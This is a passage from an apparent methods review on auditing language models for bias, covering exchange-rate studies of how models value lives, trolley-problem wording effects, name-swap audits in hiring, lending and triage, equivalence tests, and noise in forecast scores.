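The order of the groups stayed the same, so the rerun supports the claim that GPT-4o's choices favoured some groups over others, but it does not support the published sizes of the ratios. Even with the original wording, the critic's ratios for Christians and Americans were about 6 instead of about 10. The critic read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly instead of counting sampled answers, which may explain part of this gap. Changing the wording had a larger effect and divided the Christian–atheist ratio by 4.2.

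The first author replied that the prompts were meant to work like news, with the model comparing the states of the world that each option implied. A prompt that spells out both outcomes implies different states, so the utilities need not match. The author also said that adding that the people "would otherwise die" had changed the results very little, and that repeated runs had given nearly identical exchange rates.

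This defence makes the original ratio harder to interpret as the value of a life. In the critic's example, news that someone in the United States has survived malaria also suggests that the disease may be spreading there, so a person who values both lives equally could still prefer the same news about someone in Nigeria. The first author replied that terminal illness, unlike malaria, exists everywhere, so learning of a case reveals little. That weakens the example, but it doesn't explain why the ratios fell so much when the prompt stated both outcomes.

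Mazeika and colleagues had tested other wordings themselves by translating the prompts into six other languages, changing the punctuation, rephrasing the question, relabelling the options and placing the question among long programming logs. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, but a correlation stays the same if every difference shrinks by the same factor. In the critic's results, the logarithms of the values for Nigeria, Japan and the United States under the two wordings have a correlation above 0.999, although the ratio between Japan and the United States fell from 6.2 to 1.7. A high correlation is easy to get with three countries, but the same problem exists with 500 outcomes. An auditor who wants to report a ratio has to compare the ratios across wordings.

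The words used for the groups also affect the result. The study concluded that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. In a smaller test, the critic found that GPT-4o-mini valued extra years of healthy life much more when they went to "you" than when the prompt added that "you" are an AI assistant. A model may not take "you" to mean an AI, and if it doesn't, its answer is little evidence of selfishness.

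### Indifference and the neutral option

In a forced choice, a model with no preference still has to pick a letter. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o often answered "A" in such cases, whichever outcome came first. Offered $3,000 or a car, it chose "A" in both orders. When the sum was $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and when the sum was $1,000 it chose the car. The researchers concluded that always choosing the same letter is a way of expressing indifference. Averaging over the two orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, and it improved the fitted utilities' predictions of held-out choices.

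This is a good reason to use both orders. Averaging over them means that complete indifference between groups should produce an exchange rate of 1, so position alone doesn't explain the published ratios. But averaging corrects only for position. Both orders describe the outcomes in the same words, so any effect of the wording remains.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how GPT-4o responds when it can express indifference directly. They asked it about every pair of the 11 countries in the original study, in both directions and three times each. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that answer in 100% of the comparisons. The paper averages the ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so it does not provide a new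 ratio to compare with 10 to 1.

GPT-4o may have learned to declare all lives equal, in which case a forced choice could reveal a tendency that its neutral answers hide. Mazeika and colleagues similarly write that a model may deny such preferences if asked outright. Someone who uses GPT-4o to choose between two groups without a neutral option could still get biased choices. But the two scales measure different behaviour, and neither is a better measure of the model's true value of a life. The study also did not test whether GPT-4o would sacrifice American lives in a realistic task, such as advising on how to distribute medical aid.

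Khan and colleagues found similar problems in a wider test of five models. They changed only the format of 180 survey questions, for example by reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of the full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries. Two auditors using different formats could therefore match the same model's views to different countries.

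Written reasoning may change exchange rates as well. In the online discussion, the first author said that letting models reason before they choose brings the ratios "much closer to 1", and compared answering with and without reasoning to slow and fast thinking in people. The author gave no figures, and some gap may remain, although another participant took the comment to mean that the whole effect disappears. The published ratios come from models that answered with a single letter, so they are a poor guide to models that reason first.

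### Newer models and new groups

The blogger Arctotherium (2025) reran the exchange-rate experiment in October 2025 on then-current models, adding categories for race, sex and immigration status. GPT-5 valued most racial groups almost equally but valued white lives at a twentieth of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued white lives at an eighth of Black lives and an eighteenth of South Asian lives. Only Grok 4 Fast valued lives roughly equally across both race and sex. The results suggest that GPT-4o was not the only model to make unequal choices, and that such choices are avoidable.

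The sizes are as uncertain as before, because the rerun followed the original method. With the slope and variances of the invented example, a model would produce a ratio of 20 to 1 by choosing the favoured group in only 77% of one-against-one comparisons. A model with a smaller slope would produce the same ratio with an even weaker preference.

In the immigration results, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave "undocumented immigrants" the highest value of any category and "illegal aliens" the second lowest, although the two terms describe largely the same people. The experiment was not designed to test wording, but the model's choices evidently reflect how sympathetic a term sounds as well as whom it refers to. The same could be true of the terms for race. Testing several terms for each group would show how much of a ratio depends on the term.

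### The trolley problem in four wordings

Wording can also create an apparent difference between models. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o to the trolley problem and the footbridge dilemma. In both, the utilitarian answer is the one that results in the fewest deaths. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path.

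Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models, running each dilemma 1,000 times per model. The original prompt told the model that it knew the trolley problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and requested a yes or no answer and the number of people who would die. With this prompt, the reasoning models again answered yes more often than GPT-4o.

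He then ran the original prompt and three variants 100 times each. The first variant asked for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", the second described the scenario instead of naming it, and the third asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The table shows the percentage of yes answers to the trolley problem.

| Model | Original | Reversed order | Scenario described | "Morally permissible" |
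|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |

In the first two columns, GPT-4o looks far less utilitarian than the reasoning models, but in the last two it looks just as utilitarian. GPT-4o-mini, also not a reasoning model, answered yes every time to the original prompt. The data therefore don't support the claim that reasoning makes models more utilitarian on this dilemma.

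GPT-4o's low figures come mostly from missing answers. It refused or gave no clear answer to 69% of the original prompts, and answered no to only 17%. Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the words "Should I", which ask for advice. That explanation is probably incomplete, because GPT-4o answered yes in every run of the variant with the full description, which changed only the introduction to the scenario. An auditor who dropped the refusals and unclear answers would have seen yes in 14 out of 31 cases and concluded that GPT-4o was undecided.

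The original claim is better supported on the footbridge dilemma. GPT-4o never answered yes to pushing the person, whichever wording was used. When the prompt described the scenario, o3-mini answered yes in 71% of runs and o3 in 43%, compared with 2% and 5% for the original prompt. But GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, answering yes in 92% of runs when asked whether pushing was morally permissible and in at most 7% with the other wordings.

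Each wording had more than enough runs. With 100 runs and 14% yes answers, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, while switching to the described scenario moved the result by 86 points. As with the LessWrong prompts, more runs would only make the result for the original wording more precise.

GPT-4o's answers also changed between sessions nine days apart. It answered yes to the original prompt in 30% of 1,000 runs on 5 March 2026 and in 14% of 100 runs on 14 March. The version name was the same, and Himmelreich reports stable rates within each session. The gap is more than four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. He suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or servers, and recommends recording the system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI returns with each answer to identify the server configuration. He had not recorded it, so the cause remains unknown.

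### Sampling wordings

To make a claim about more than one prompt, an auditor has to treat wordings as a sample, like the pairs of prompts in a salary audit. The auditor should decide before the runs which wordings count as the same question. The dispute over exchange rates shows why, since the critic considered the two prompts equivalent and the first author did not. An auditor could write down, for instance, that every prompt must state what happens to both groups, but that the phrasing, the order and the terms for the groups may vary.

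The next step is to collect wordings that follow these rules without looking at the results. Several people can write them independently, or a model can produce paraphrases for people to check. Himmelreich chose his variants to test suspected problems. This is a good way to check whether a result is fragile, but the spread between such variants does not estimate the spread between ordinary phrasings.

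The auditor then runs every wording several times and calculates one result per wording. Suppose that six wordings give exchange rates of 6.0, 4.5, 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2. Ratios are easier to average as logarithms:

- **Mean of the logarithms:** 0.946, which corresponds to a ratio of 2.6.
- **Standard deviation between wordings:** 0.631. One standard deviation multiplies or divides the ratio by 1.9.
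- **Standard error of the mean:** 0.631 / √6 = 0.258.
- **95% confidence interval for the average ratio:** 0.946 ± 2.57 × 0.258, or ratios from 1.3 to 5.0. The multiplier is 2.57 because six wordings leave five degrees of freedom.
- **95% range for one new wording:** 0.946 ± 2.57 × 0.631 × √(1 + 1/6), or ratios from 0.45 to 15. This is a *prediction interval*.

The average ratio over wordings of this kind is probably above 1, so the model tends to favour one group, but the next wording could give a ratio of 10 or reverse the direction. The average and its confidence interval don't show this spread, so an auditor should also report the prediction interval and, with this few wordings, all six results.

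As in the salary audit, more runs would hardly help. If run-to-run noise gives the logarithm of each wording's ratio a standard error of 0.1, eliminating that noise would reduce the standard deviation between wordings only from 0.631 to 0.623.

A few wordings can show that wording matters without giving a useful average. The critic's two ratios for Christians and atheists, 5.9 and 1.4, have a geometric mean of 2.9. With one degree of freedom, the t multiplier is 12.7, and the 95% confidence interval extends from that mean by a factor of about 9,000 in each direction.

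## Hiring, lending and triage: when finding no difference is evidence

When an auditor finds no significant difference between two groups, the model may treat them alike, or the audit may have been too small to detect a difference. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had to separate these explanations in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* after their audit found almost nothing. They tested whether a bias that another researcher had found in decisions about charity also appears in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, mostly about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, and compared cases that differed only in the person's name.

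### A bias that changed direction with the format

The earlier result comes from *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), in which 14 models judged invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. When the models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, those with Asian names scored 0.05 points higher than those with white names, and those with Black names scored 0.09 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14). When they ranked several appeals side by side, those with Asian names placed 0.067 positions behind those with white names (0.017 to 0.116), and those with Black names did about as well as those with white names. These gaps are small, but two auditors using different formats could have reported opposite biases in the same models. Lukk argues that this helps explain why earlier audits disagree.

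For each of their three domains, Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 profiles without names from a benchmark that Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues published in *AgentFairBench* (2026). They paired every profile with each of 40 full names, ten for each of four racial groups. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked applications in sets of four.

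The models were allowed to give equal ranks, and they tied every set in which the four applications differed only in the names. They also tied every set in which the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties provide no information specific to race. The ranking results therefore come from "disguised" sets, in which the four candidates differ in quality as well as in name. Each racial group appears equally often at each level of quality and in each place on the list, so differences in quality and position cancel out over all the sets.

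Before collecting any data, Vohra and Ravikiran chose as their main test whether the gap between Black and white job applicants differs between rating and ranking. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They acknowledge that this interval is too wide to settle the question. Lukk's advantage of 0.09 points for Black names would be only about 0.07 standard deviations of the hiring ratings. Black applicants were also an unfortunate choice for the main test, because Lukk found a penalty in ranking for Asian names and none for Black names. The same test for Asian applicants gave −0.02, with a wider interval (−0.29 to 0.24).

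Within each format, the hiring results for Black names compared with white names were:

| Format | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | +0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Ranking | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to 0.20 |
| Yes-or-no decision | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.2 |

The precision that makes the decisions look like the strongest evidence of equal treatment comes partly from the profiles used. The models shortlisted 56% of applicants. If each decision had been an independent draw with that probability, the standard error of the gap would have been about 2.9 percentage points, but the reported one is 0.17. The models must therefore have almost always made the same decision about a profile whatever the name. A name can change a decision only when the candidate is borderline, and 12 résumés may include few such candidates.

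### Thirty-six chances of a false alarm

The plan included 36 comparisons, with four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white names, and women against men) in each combination of three domains and three formats. If no real differences existed, an auditor testing each comparison at the 5% level would expect 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 false positives. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%.

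Auditors can correct for this by requiring smaller p-values. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0014 for 36 tests and keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Vohra and Ravikiran used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. As *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* explains, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is below 0.05 × rank / number of tests, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

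For five invented tests, the calculation looks like this:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.05 | No |

The second result counts even though it misses its own threshold, because the third meets its threshold. Under Bonferroni, the threshold would be 0.01 for all five tests, and only the first result would count.

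None of the 36 real comparisons was significant after the correction. The smallest p-value, roughly 0.0025, came from lending, where Black names got ratings 0.045 points higher than white names (0.016 to 0.074). This difference is about three standard errors from zero and would be clearly significant in a single test. But with 36 tests, the threshold for the smallest p-value is 0.0014. The lending result would also have counted if any larger p-value had met its own threshold, but none did.

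The correction also makes real differences harder to find, so the fact that none survived it is weak evidence of equal treatment. The rating gaps in hiring and lending are almost the same size, and both favour Black names. In hiring, four of the five models favoured Black names. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that a small, consistent advantage in ratings would fit these results.

### Showing that a difference is small

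To show that a difference is small, an auditor can use an *equivalence test*, which starts from the assumption that the difference is large and checks whether the data rule that out. Lakens (2017) describes the usual version in *Equivalence Tests*. It comes from drug research, where companies want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) recommends the same test for claims that a compressed model is as good as the original, because no difference is detectable in a small enough evaluation.

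For the hiring rankings, the steps are:

1. Choose a margin, the smallest gap that would matter. Vohra and Ravikiran used 0.067 positions, the largest ranking gap in Lukk's study.
2. Estimate the gap and its standard error. The 150 original sets were too few, so they added 600. Over all 750 sets, Black names ranked 0.008 positions better than white names, with a standard error of 0.0265.
3. Test whether Black names could be worse off by 0.067 positions or more. The estimate is 0.008 + 0.067 = 0.075 above that value, or 2.83 standard errors, so p = 0.002.
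4. Test whether they could be better off by 0.067 positions or more. The estimate is 0.067 − 0.008 = 0.059 below that value, or 2.23 standard errors, so p = 0.013.
5. If both p-values are below 0.05, conclude that the gap is smaller than the margin in either direction.

The 90% confidence interval leads to the same conclusion, since it runs from −0.036 to 0.052, entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error. Vohra and Ravikiran report 0.052, the end further from zero, as the upper limit on any hiring penalty. This is cautious, because positive values favour Black names and the largest penalty in the interval is 0.036. A gap of 0.052 positions would amount to moving a candidate by one place in about one ranking out of 19.

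However, the limit applies only to Black names, while the published penalty of 0.067 was for Asian names. The audit therefore rules out a gap of that size for Black names but doesn't show that the penalty for Asian names is absent from hiring.

Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they added the 600 sets after seeing the first result. Collecting more data until a test succeeds can produce false conclusions. Here the new sets pass the test on their own, with a gap of 0.005 positions and a 90% interval from about −0.045 to 0.055, also within the margin.

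The ranking question remains open in lending and triage. The standard errors are 0.047 and 0.083 positions, so the 90% intervals extend 0.077 and 0.137 positions on either side of the estimate. Even an observed gap of zero could not have shown that the true gap was below 0.067. By Lakens's formula, when the true gap is zero, a test has an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within the margin if the margin is 2.93 times the standard error. For a margin of 0.067, that would take roughly 630 sets in lending and 2,000 in triage, instead of 150.

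Combining an equivalence test with an ordinary significance test gives four possible outcomes, all of which occur in this audit:

| Result | Estimate | Margin | Different from zero? | Smaller than the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black names, hiring ranking, 750 sets | +0.008 positions | 0.067 | Not shown | Yes |
| Black names, lending rating | +0.045 points | 0.090 | Yes, before correction | Yes |
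| First-listed candidate, ranking | +0.11 positions | 0.067 | Yes | Not shown |
| Black names, hiring ranking, first 150 sets | +0.03 positions | 0.067 | Not shown | Not shown |

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, build this into a rule for regulators with three verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information, so a company can't pass by running an audit too small to find anything. The rule also separates detectable effects from large ones. When Huang and Hooker tested whether 34 car insurers in Illinois used pricing factors that stand in for race, all 34 showed a statistically significant effect, but only 16 exceeded the threshold for a substantial one.

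Any gap can pass an equivalence test if the margin is wide enough, so the result is meaningful only if the margin is well chosen. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that a limit calculated from the data can rule out larger effects but does not establish equivalence unless the researchers decided beforehand what counts as negligible. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their margins before these tests, but they based them on Lukk's results rather than on a judgement about how much harm is acceptable to applicants.

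Using a published effect as the margin also treats an uncertain estimate as exact. The hiring ratings pass narrowly, with a limit of 0.084 points against a margin of 0.090 (p = 0.029), but Lukk's interval for the 0.090 estimate ran from 0.05 to 0.14. The hiring and charity estimates differ by 0.043 points, with a standard error of about 0.033, so the true advantage could be the same in both.

### Planted disparities and placebo arms

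An auditor can check an analysis by adding a gap of known size, called a *planted disparity*, to the data and seeing whether the analysis finds it. In the invented salary audit, adding $5,000 to each of Daniel's answers should raise the gap from $3,000 to $8,000. That result is obvious, but in an analysis with rankings, several models and statistical adjustments, the check can reveal a mistake or a lack of precision.

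Vohra and Ravikiran planted four disparities in the triage rankings:

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The recovered gaps rise with the planted ones, so the analysis can detect differences. But the intervals for the two smallest planted gaps include zero, and the published ranking gap of 0.067 lies between those two gaps. The check is therefore evidence that the audit would have found a large gap, but not that it would have found one of the size in dispute. The paper does not explain why the interval for the planted gap of 0.25 is less than half as wide as the others.

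Changing the answers afterwards tests only the analysis. It can't show that the models associated the names with racial groups, which Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure. Repeating the original experiment does involve the models. When they gave Lukk's charity appeals to their own five models, Black names gained 0.193 points in ratings (−0.133 to 0.544) and Asian names lost 0.064 positions in rankings (−0.173 to 0.044). Both gaps are in the same direction as the published ones, but the intervals are too wide to confirm or contradict them.

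A *placebo arm* checks for the opposite error, finding a difference where none exists. Vohra and Ravikiran made disguised sets in which all four names came from the same group and divided the candidates into made-up groups. Any consistent gap between those groups would be a false alarm. If far more than 5% of such comparisons were significant at the 5% level, the standard errors would be too small, perhaps because the auditor had counted repeated runs as independent.

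The placebo arm also exposed a problem with a question about whether the models recognised the audit. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests and had it choose the likely purpose from a list. Including "a test of fairness or demographic bias" in the list evidently led the models to choose it. They chose it for 70% of the disguised sets but also for 74% of the placebo sets, which contained no comparison between groups, so the 70% does not show that the disguise failed. When the models described the purpose in their own words, only 2% of answers about disguised sets and 5% about placebo sets mentioned fairness or bias, compared with 89% for sets that differed only in racially distinctive names.

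### Noise that looks like bias

Measuring noise with the wrong statistic can make a model appear biased. In an early draft of their study, Morla and colleagues compared six groups defined by race and gender. They divided the gap between the highest and lowest groups by the typical difference between two identical runs. The ratio was about 2.4, which they took as evidence of substantial bias.

But the range of six random answers is larger than the difference between two, even if all the answers come from the same distribution. For a normal distribution, the expected range is 2.53 standard deviations for six answers and 1.13 for two, so the ratio would be about 2.25 without bias. Morla and colleagues corrected the error by comparing the six groups with the range of six answers simulated from run-to-run noise. In their new data, this reduced the number with a ratio above 1 from 32 of the 40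 cases to 10. They set most of these ten aside because the model's answers hardly varied between runs, which makes the ratio unstable.

They also tested whether the same groups consistently scored lower. They shuffled the group labels within each profile and checked how often this produced gaps as large as the real ones. In four of 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt, all in hiring, the differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. White men's names scored lowest in all four, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. The researchers could detect this effect only after doubling the number of hiring profiles from 12 to 24. Vohra and Ravikiran used the original 12, so they could have missed a similar effect.

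Spelling mistakes can also produce false findings of bias when a model acts as the judge. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four models read 3,822 short texts and decide whether each supported one of two people or neither. A typical question was which of two employees lacked stamina, when the text gave no reason to name either. The researchers then added typing errors to about 30% of the words and repeated the test.

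| Judge | Changed from neutral to naming a person | Changed from naming a person to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

The weakest judge had originally called about 2,110 texts neutral and named a person in about 1,710, so a shortage of judgements that could change in the other direction doesn't explain the imbalance. GPT-5.4 showed no clear imbalance. Because the texts came from only 42 questions with different names inserted, Ryu and colleagues also counted by question, adding informal spelling and missing punctuation to the typing errors. For Llama, new judgements in favour of a person outnumbered lost ones in 41 of the 42 questions and equalled them in the other.

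The study calls such changes fabricated bias, although it did not check whether the judges chose the person a stereotype would suggest. An auditor who uses a weak judge to compare texts about two groups could still find more "bias" in whichever group's texts contain more mistakes. Running the judge more times would not remove this error.

### The advantage of being listed first

In the disguised rankings, candidates gained 0.11 positions (0.03 to 0.18) when they were first on the list. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, found a similar effect when 20 models chose between two people for something desirable, such as a promotion or a mortgage. The models chose the first person in 57.2% of almost 24,000 decisions and the woman over the man in 56.4%, so order mattered about as much as gender. Longer lists may strengthen the effect, as *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports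 that models' choices shift further towards the start of a list as options are added, even when the correct answers are evenly spread.

Position effects bias an audit if one group appears first more often. Suppose a model has no preference between men and women but chooses the first person 57.2% of the time. If women come first in 60% of the pairs, the model will choose them in 0.6 × 57.2 + 0.4 × 42.8 = 51.4% of cases, and the auditor will see a gap of 2.9 percentage points between women and men. With 24,000 decisions, that gap would be highly significant. Rotating the order, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, removes the effect from the comparison between groups, but a real applicant whose file comes last would still be at a disadvantage.

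### Two groups with different applications

To test whether wording mattered, Vohra and Ravikiran reran some of the hiring ratings with two rephrased instructions. With one, Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than white names (−0.42 to −0.22). This gap was about seven times as large as the one with the original instruction and in the opposite direction, so a harmless rephrasing seemed to have made the models discriminate.

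In fact, the two groups had different applications. The rerun paired names with profiles on a fixed schedule that covered only some of the possible combinations. Such a schedule can give the groups different profiles if the number of names and the number of profiles share a common factor. Suppose an auditor alternates Black and white names and assigns them in turn to four résumés. The first and third résumés then always get Black names, and the second and fourth always get white ones, however many names the auditor uses.

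The gap existed before the wording changed. Under the original instruction, the applications that got Black names in the rerun had averaged 2.96 points and those that got white names 3.39, a difference of 0.43. With the new wording, the plain averages were 3.01 and 3.43, a difference of 0.42. (The figure of 0.32 comes from a regression.) Vohra and Ravikiran measured how the new wording changed the gap on the same applications and found an effect of −0.01 points (−0.07 to 0.06). In a fresh rerun that gave every application the same number of names from each group, the effect was +0.01 (−0.05 to 0.07).

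A confidence interval measures only random error, so the narrow interval around −0.32 could not show whether the comparison was fair. The simplest protection is to assign every application to every group. Rozado did this by showing each pair of documents twice with the gender or ethnicity labels swapped. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a similar safeguard of writing neutral applications first and adding the identities afterwards. If an auditor can test only some of the combinations, comparing the groups' average scores under the original prompt can reveal an imbalance.

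### How much the audit decides

Vohra and Ravikiran's results only partly support their conclusion that audit verdicts depend more on how auditors construct the audit than on demographic bias. Being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the rankings. But the interval for the difference between these effects is −0.167 to 0.057, so the data do not show which is larger. Among the auditors' other choices, rephrasing the instructions had almost no effect, and neither switching from rating to ranking nor having the models answer through a software function measurably changed the verdict.

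The false gap of 0.32 and the misleading question about the audit's purpose show that errors in construction can produce a wrong verdict, but not that well-constructed audits of the same model disagree. Lukk's study is better evidence for that. When the models divided $10,000 among applicants, the average gap between white and other names was $36 if the appeals were otherwise identical and $121 if they were disguised among different appeals. Differences between models also matter, since *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that racial bias in résumé screening changed direction from one generation of models to the next.

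Vohra and Ravikiran also suggest that forbidding ties caused part of Lukk's reversal, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. In Lukk's disguised sets, the models tried to give tied ranks in only 0.06% of the comparisons by race, yet the penalty for Asian names was larger there than in the sets with identical appeals (0.075 positions compared with 0.050).

The paper acknowledges limits to the audit's null results, which come from only 12 profiles per domain and so provide little information about other applicants. If the racial gap in hiring rankings varied between profiles with a standard deviation of 0.1 positions, the choice of profiles would add a standard error of 0.1 / √12, or 0.029. Because the 750 sets reuse the same profiles, the interval calculated from them mostly excludes this error. Including it would move the interval's limit from 0.052 to about 0.072 positions, beyond the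 margin of 0.067.

The paper also states that its equivalence limits include no separate component for variation between runs. This omission matters less for ordinary run noise, which adds to the scatter between applications and so already widens the intervals. But the intervals don't account for changes that affect a whole session, like the one that apparently halved GPT-4o's rate of yes answers to the trolley problem within nine days. If the gap between Black and white names varied between sessions with a standard deviation of just 0.025 positions, the hiring rankings would no longer pass the equivalence test. Estimating that variation would require repeating the whole data collection on several dates.

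## Forecasts and essay scores: separating bias from noise when the answer is known

Because forecasts and essay scores can be checked against a known answer, auditors can work out how much of a model's error is run-to-run noise and how much is bias that would remain however many runs they averaged.

The usual measure of error for forecasts is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

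### What averaging ten runs removes

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had GPT-5.1 forecast 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a public test that takes its questions from prediction markets and sources such as economic databases. The model could search the web only for news from before each question's release. The Brier score was 0.1517 for a single run per question and 0.1417 for the average of ten runs.

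These two scores are enough to estimate the run-to-run standard deviation. By the error identity, the expected score of an average of k runs is:

Brier score = floor + σ²/k

Here σ² is the run-to-run variance, averaged over the questions, and the floor is the score that unlimited runs would reach. Going from one run to ten removes nine tenths of σ²:

- **Variance:** (0.151657 − 0.141696) / 0.9 = 0.01107
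- **Standard deviation:** √0.01107 = 0.105, or 10.5 percentage points
- **Floor:** 0.151657 − 0.01107 = 0.1406

| Runs averaged | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1517 |
| 2 | 0.1461 |
| 5 | 0.1428 |
| 10 | 0.1417 |
| 100 | 0.1407 |
| Unlimited | 0.1406 |

A standard deviation of 10.5 points is large for anyone who relies on one forecast, but noise makes up only 7% of the single-run score. The other 93% is the floor, which combines the model's systematic errors with the unpredictability of the events. Even a perfect forecaster averages a score of 0.21 on events with a true probability of 70%.

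The estimate of 10.5 points is rough, because the single-run score depends on which run came first. Allowing for that gives a 95% interval from about 7 to 13 points. The calculation also assumes that the baseline is a single run. The paper defines it as the first of the ten runs but in one passage calls it an ensemble mean. If it were already an average, single runs would be noisier than estimated.

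Yuan and colleagues also asked for the probability that each event would not happen, which allows a check that doesn't depend on outcomes. The two probabilities should add up to 1. The mean squared departure from 1 was 0.0468 for single runs and 0.0112 for ten-run averages. By the same arithmetic, unlimited runs would reduce it to about 0.007, so roughly 85% of the single-run figure was noise. The implied standard deviation is about 14 points per forecast, which suggests that the reversed questions produced noisier answers than the originals.

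The floor applies only to averaging runs. Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model to read the forecasts and reasoning for several related questions and revise each forecast. The revised forecasts scored 0.1375, below the floor of 0.1406, but their advantage over the ten-run average was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

### Ways to combine repeated forecasts

A plain average is hard to beat. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater that runs ten independent searches and forecasts per question. They compared several ways to combine the ten forecasts on a set of ForecastBench questions:

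| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.1182 or 0.1199 |
| Mean | 0.1140 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 0.1142 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| A model picks one of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| A model searches for facts to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

A model that read the ten forecasts and wrote its own did worse than the mean of the ten. Alur and colleagues examined its reasoning and found that it gave too much weight to outliers. The best method had a model identify what the forecasts disagreed about, such as how often similar events had happened before, and look it up. The system used the new forecast only if the model was highly confident in the change, and otherwise kept the mean.

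The evidence that this method beats the mean is weak. Its advantage is 0.0015, which is smaller than the 0.0017 gap between the paper's two scores for a single forecast. Those scores apparently differ because each comparison used a different random choice of forecasts. The mean beats a single forecast by a larger margin, 0.0042 or 0.0059 depending on which of the two scores is the baseline. These two margins imply a run-to-run standard deviation of 7 to 8 points.

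Correcting a systematic error helped more than averaging. Alur and colleagues found that models give probabilities too close to 50%. They therefore multiplied the log-odds of each averaged forecast by √3, which moves 70% to 81% and 30% to 19%. This lowered the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, an improvement that more runs could not have produced.

Such a correction may not work for another system. When Yuan and colleagues applied the same formula to GPT-5.1's forecasts, the Brier score rose by 1.7%. This may be partly because they applied it to single runs. Pushing forecasts away from 50% also amplifies their noise, and the earlier study had mostly removed that noise by averaging.

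### Similar scores from different errors

Two models can have the same Brier score for different reasons. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events and rewarded each copy according to a different scoring rule. They then collected five forecasts from each copy on each of 965 new questions.

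They compared the errors using a statistical model that divides error into three parts. *Bias* is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. *Information* is the variation in forecasts that correlates with the outcomes, and *noise* is the variation that doesn't. The table shows how much each part contributed to the improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of that model's Brier score. A negative number means that part got worse.

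| Reward | Brier score | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 0.1653 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier score | 0.1648 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| A rule focused on forecasts near 50% | 0.1731 | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

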